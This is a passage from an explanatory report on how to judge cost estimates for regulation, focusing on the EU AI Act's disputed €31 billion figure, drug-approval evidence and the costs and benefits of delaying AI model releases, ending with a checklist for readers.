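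Simpson explains why a count of 14 forecasts that were too high and three that were too low doesn't prove bias. Suppose nine rules cost $5 million each and a tenth costs $55 million, for an average of $10 million. A forecaster who can't tell the rules apart and predicts $10 million for each is right on average, but too high nine times out of ten. Dividing each forecast by the actual cost and averaging the results gives 1.8, which wrongly suggests that the forecaster overestimates costs by 80%.

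In a test on 18 rules, Simpson couldn't reject the possibility that the forecasts were right on average, but a test on so few rules could easily miss a substantial bias. He also summarises a US government review of 40 rules, in which 16 forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right.

These studies compare direct costs, such as new equipment, and leave out indirect ones, according to Harrington and colleagues. They therefore give good reason to doubt large estimates of compliance costs, especially from industry, but they can't show whether economists overestimate the cost of delay.

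### The €31 billion estimate for the AI Act

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. Three months later, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry think tank.

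The figure drew on a study that the think tank CEPS and two partners had done for the Commission. They had estimated that complying would add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) says Mueller probably applied that 17% to all European investment in AI, although the study assumed that the main duties would cover only 10% of systems. The Commission expected between 5 and 15%. If €31 billion is the cost when the rules cover everything, the cost at other levels of coverage is easy to work out:

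| Share of AI investment covered | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100% | €31.0 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion |

*Calculated from Mueller's total. It assumes that high-risk systems cost as much to build as others.*

The 35% is the share of the economy that Mueller placed in high-risk sectors, such as education and health. CEPS objects that the draft covered particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered software that grades students or decides who is admitted. CEPS adds that companies already do some of the required work, such as making sure their systems are accurate, so even €3.1 billion is probably too high.

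In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended the figure, saying that it included the cost of setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for controlling how a product is made. Commission staff had left out this cost because most companies already had such a system. Medical device makers may well have one, but a start-up that sorts job applications is less likely to.

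He also said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thinks he added its highest estimate for setting up a new system, €330,000, to a yearly maintenance cost of €71,400. A company pays the setup cost only once and can use the same system for later products.

CEPS was defending its own work, but its main objection is convincing. Later events also made Mueller's figure look too high. He expected companies to have spent the money by 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. Some companies did prepare early.

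The €31 billion figure has stayed in use longer than the forecast it came from. In March 2026, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article gives that figure only in its headline. Its text estimates that the act costs €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion.

Mueller and CEPS both estimated the cost of compliance, which is only part of the safety tax. According to ITIF's summary of Mueller's report, the estimate leaves out lost investment, slower adoption of digital technology and entrepreneurs who move abroad. The €31 billion is probably far too high as a compliance cost, and it can't be used to estimate the cost of delay. The draft required companies to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. If they do so after 2027, researchers will know much better how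 many systems the law covers.

### Can approval increase demand?

Estimates of the drug lag often assume that people would have used a drug just as much without a regulator's approval. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) argue in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* that approval can make people more willing to use a product.

In their model, even the company doesn't know exactly how good its product is. Suppose it estimates a 40% success rate, as if the product had worked in four trials out of ten. The company earns money from anything it sells, so without a regulator it would sell the product straight away. If the regulator requires at least 41%, the company has to run another trial. A success raises the estimate to 5/11 (45%), and the product can go on sale. A failure lowers it to 4/11 (36%), and the company must try again or give up.

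Buyers then find fewer bad products on the market and know more about the rest, so more buyers are willing to try a product. A cost-benefit analysis that holds demand fixed misses this gain. The three researchers warn that their model leaves out some costs of approval, so it isn't a complete argument for creating an FDA for other products.

Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2026), in *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, found a similar effect in practice. They studied drugs already on sale when the FDA approved them for another disease. Doctors could already prescribe the drugs for that disease, but approval raised this use by 25% within a year. The increase came from higher demand, not from insurers relaxing their restrictions.

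If approval had the same effect on an AI model that people use for 180 days, a short wait could increase the model's total use. After a 30-day wait, people would use the model 25% more for the remaining 150 days, which equals 187.5 days of ordinary use. A 90-day wait would reduce total use to the equivalent of 112.5 days. A 36-day wait would leave total use unchanged.

That calculation overstates the benefit of approval, because doctors took up to a year to respond to it, and an AI model would be out of date by then. Later drug approvals for the same disease also had smaller effects. And 115 million American adults already use AI without any official approval, so most are clearly not waiting for it.

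The argument is stronger for buyers such as hospitals, which may be unable to test a product themselves. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval for frontier AI, notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Researchers could repeat the study by Berger and colleagues on software that gains approval for a second use.

### Reasons an estimate may be too low

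When a rule leads companies to abandon products, it can look cheaper than expected, because those companies pay nothing to comply. If 100 companies would each spend €300,000 on compliance, the total is €30 million. If 30 of them give up instead, the total falls to €21 million, but society loses 30 products.

Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned it after looking at the AI Act's requirements. This is one story from a trade association that wants looser rules. The loss is the value of the production the camera would have saved, minus the cost of the camera and of any accidents if it mistook a worker for an animal.

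Missing products matter most when complying costs the same no matter how few customers a company has, because small markets may then not be worth serving. Once the EU's duties begin, researchers could compare new products in high-risk uses with those in similar uses that the law doesn't cover. They would also need to check whether companies had moved from the covered uses to the others, as drug companies may switch diseases when reviews for one are slow.

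Estimates can also miss benefits in other fields. The reply to Hassett gives faster drug discovery as an example. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that AI does little to shorten the work of proving that a drug is safe and effective in patients. Finding a compound three months later delays patients' access by three months if it goes straight into a trial, but may make no difference if compounds wait a year for a place in one. Records of when researchers found each compound and when its trial began would help to distinguish these cases. Estimates based on economic growth already include part of this benefit, so adding the value of new drugs to them would count that part twice.

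Delays can also build up from one model to the next. Suppose a rule delays each of ten models by 30 days. The tenth model arrives 300 days late if developers have to stop work during every review, but only 30 days late if they keep working. The June order doesn't restrict companies' own research, so its delays shouldn't add up much, but those from Amodei's proposed waiting period could. Companies could help show whether delays add up by publishing when they started work on each model.

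### When delay might not have a net cost

The 30-day wait in the earlier example cost $0.5 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the wait is worth it if it reduces the chance of one by more than 1 in 20,000. A rule that reduced the chance by exactly that much would break even, but at two models a year it would prevent only one catastrophe every 10,000 years on average. As in Simpson's example, the usual result is a poor guide to the average, because in almost every year the rule would look like a waste of $1 billion.

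Unlikely but very large benefits cause the same problem. If releasing the model 30 days sooner also brought a 1 in 20,000 chance of a discovery worth $10 trillion, the cost of waiting would double. Nobody can measure probabilities this small by watching ordinary releases. A badly timed delay could also increase the risk, as in Gan's model.

This is a serious problem for rules about biological weapons or loss of control over AI, but not for most rules about everyday products. Driverless taxis crash often enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers, and software that sorts job applications makes enough decisions for auditors to check. For rarer dangers, governments could test their reviewers by giving them models with known dangerous flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find.

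People also disagree about what should count as normal. A two-month review seems to take a benefit away if companies can normally release a model unless somebody proves it is harmful, but if they normally need approval first, letting them skip the review seems to expose the public to harm. The AI Now Institute favours review before release because companies would then have to prove that their models are safe.

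This choice makes no difference in a complete calculation. If two months of use would bring $1 billion in benefits and cause $0.4 billion in harm, releasing the model two months early is better by $0.6 billion under either system. But nobody has complete figures, and it is tempting to count anything unproven as zero. Someone who leaves out unproven harms may conclude that the delay costs the full $1 billion, while someone who leaves out unproven benefits may conclude that it costs nothing.

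The choice can also affect surveys, because people often demand more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only how much money people would want for giving up access, so asking what they would pay for it might have given a lower figure. Researchers could put the two questions to similar groups and report both answers.

### A checklist for reading an estimate

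- **The alternative:** What would have happened without the rule, and does the conclusion survive a more cautious forecast?
- **The delay:** Does the rule hold back research, release or only some uses, and does every update start the wait again?
- **The substitute:** What can people use in the meantime, including foreign models?
- **The measure:** Is the figure for compliance costs, company revenue or welfare?
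- **The other side:** Does it subtract the harm that the delay would prevent?
- **The missing effects:** Does it include abandoned products, benefits in other fields and any extra demand that approval creates?
- **The author:** Who would gain from a high or low figure, and has anyone with the opposite interest checked it?
- **The weakest number:** Which assumption changes the result most, and has anyone measured it?
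- **The extremes:** Would a tiny change in the chance of a catastrophe or a huge benefit turn a net cost into a net gain?
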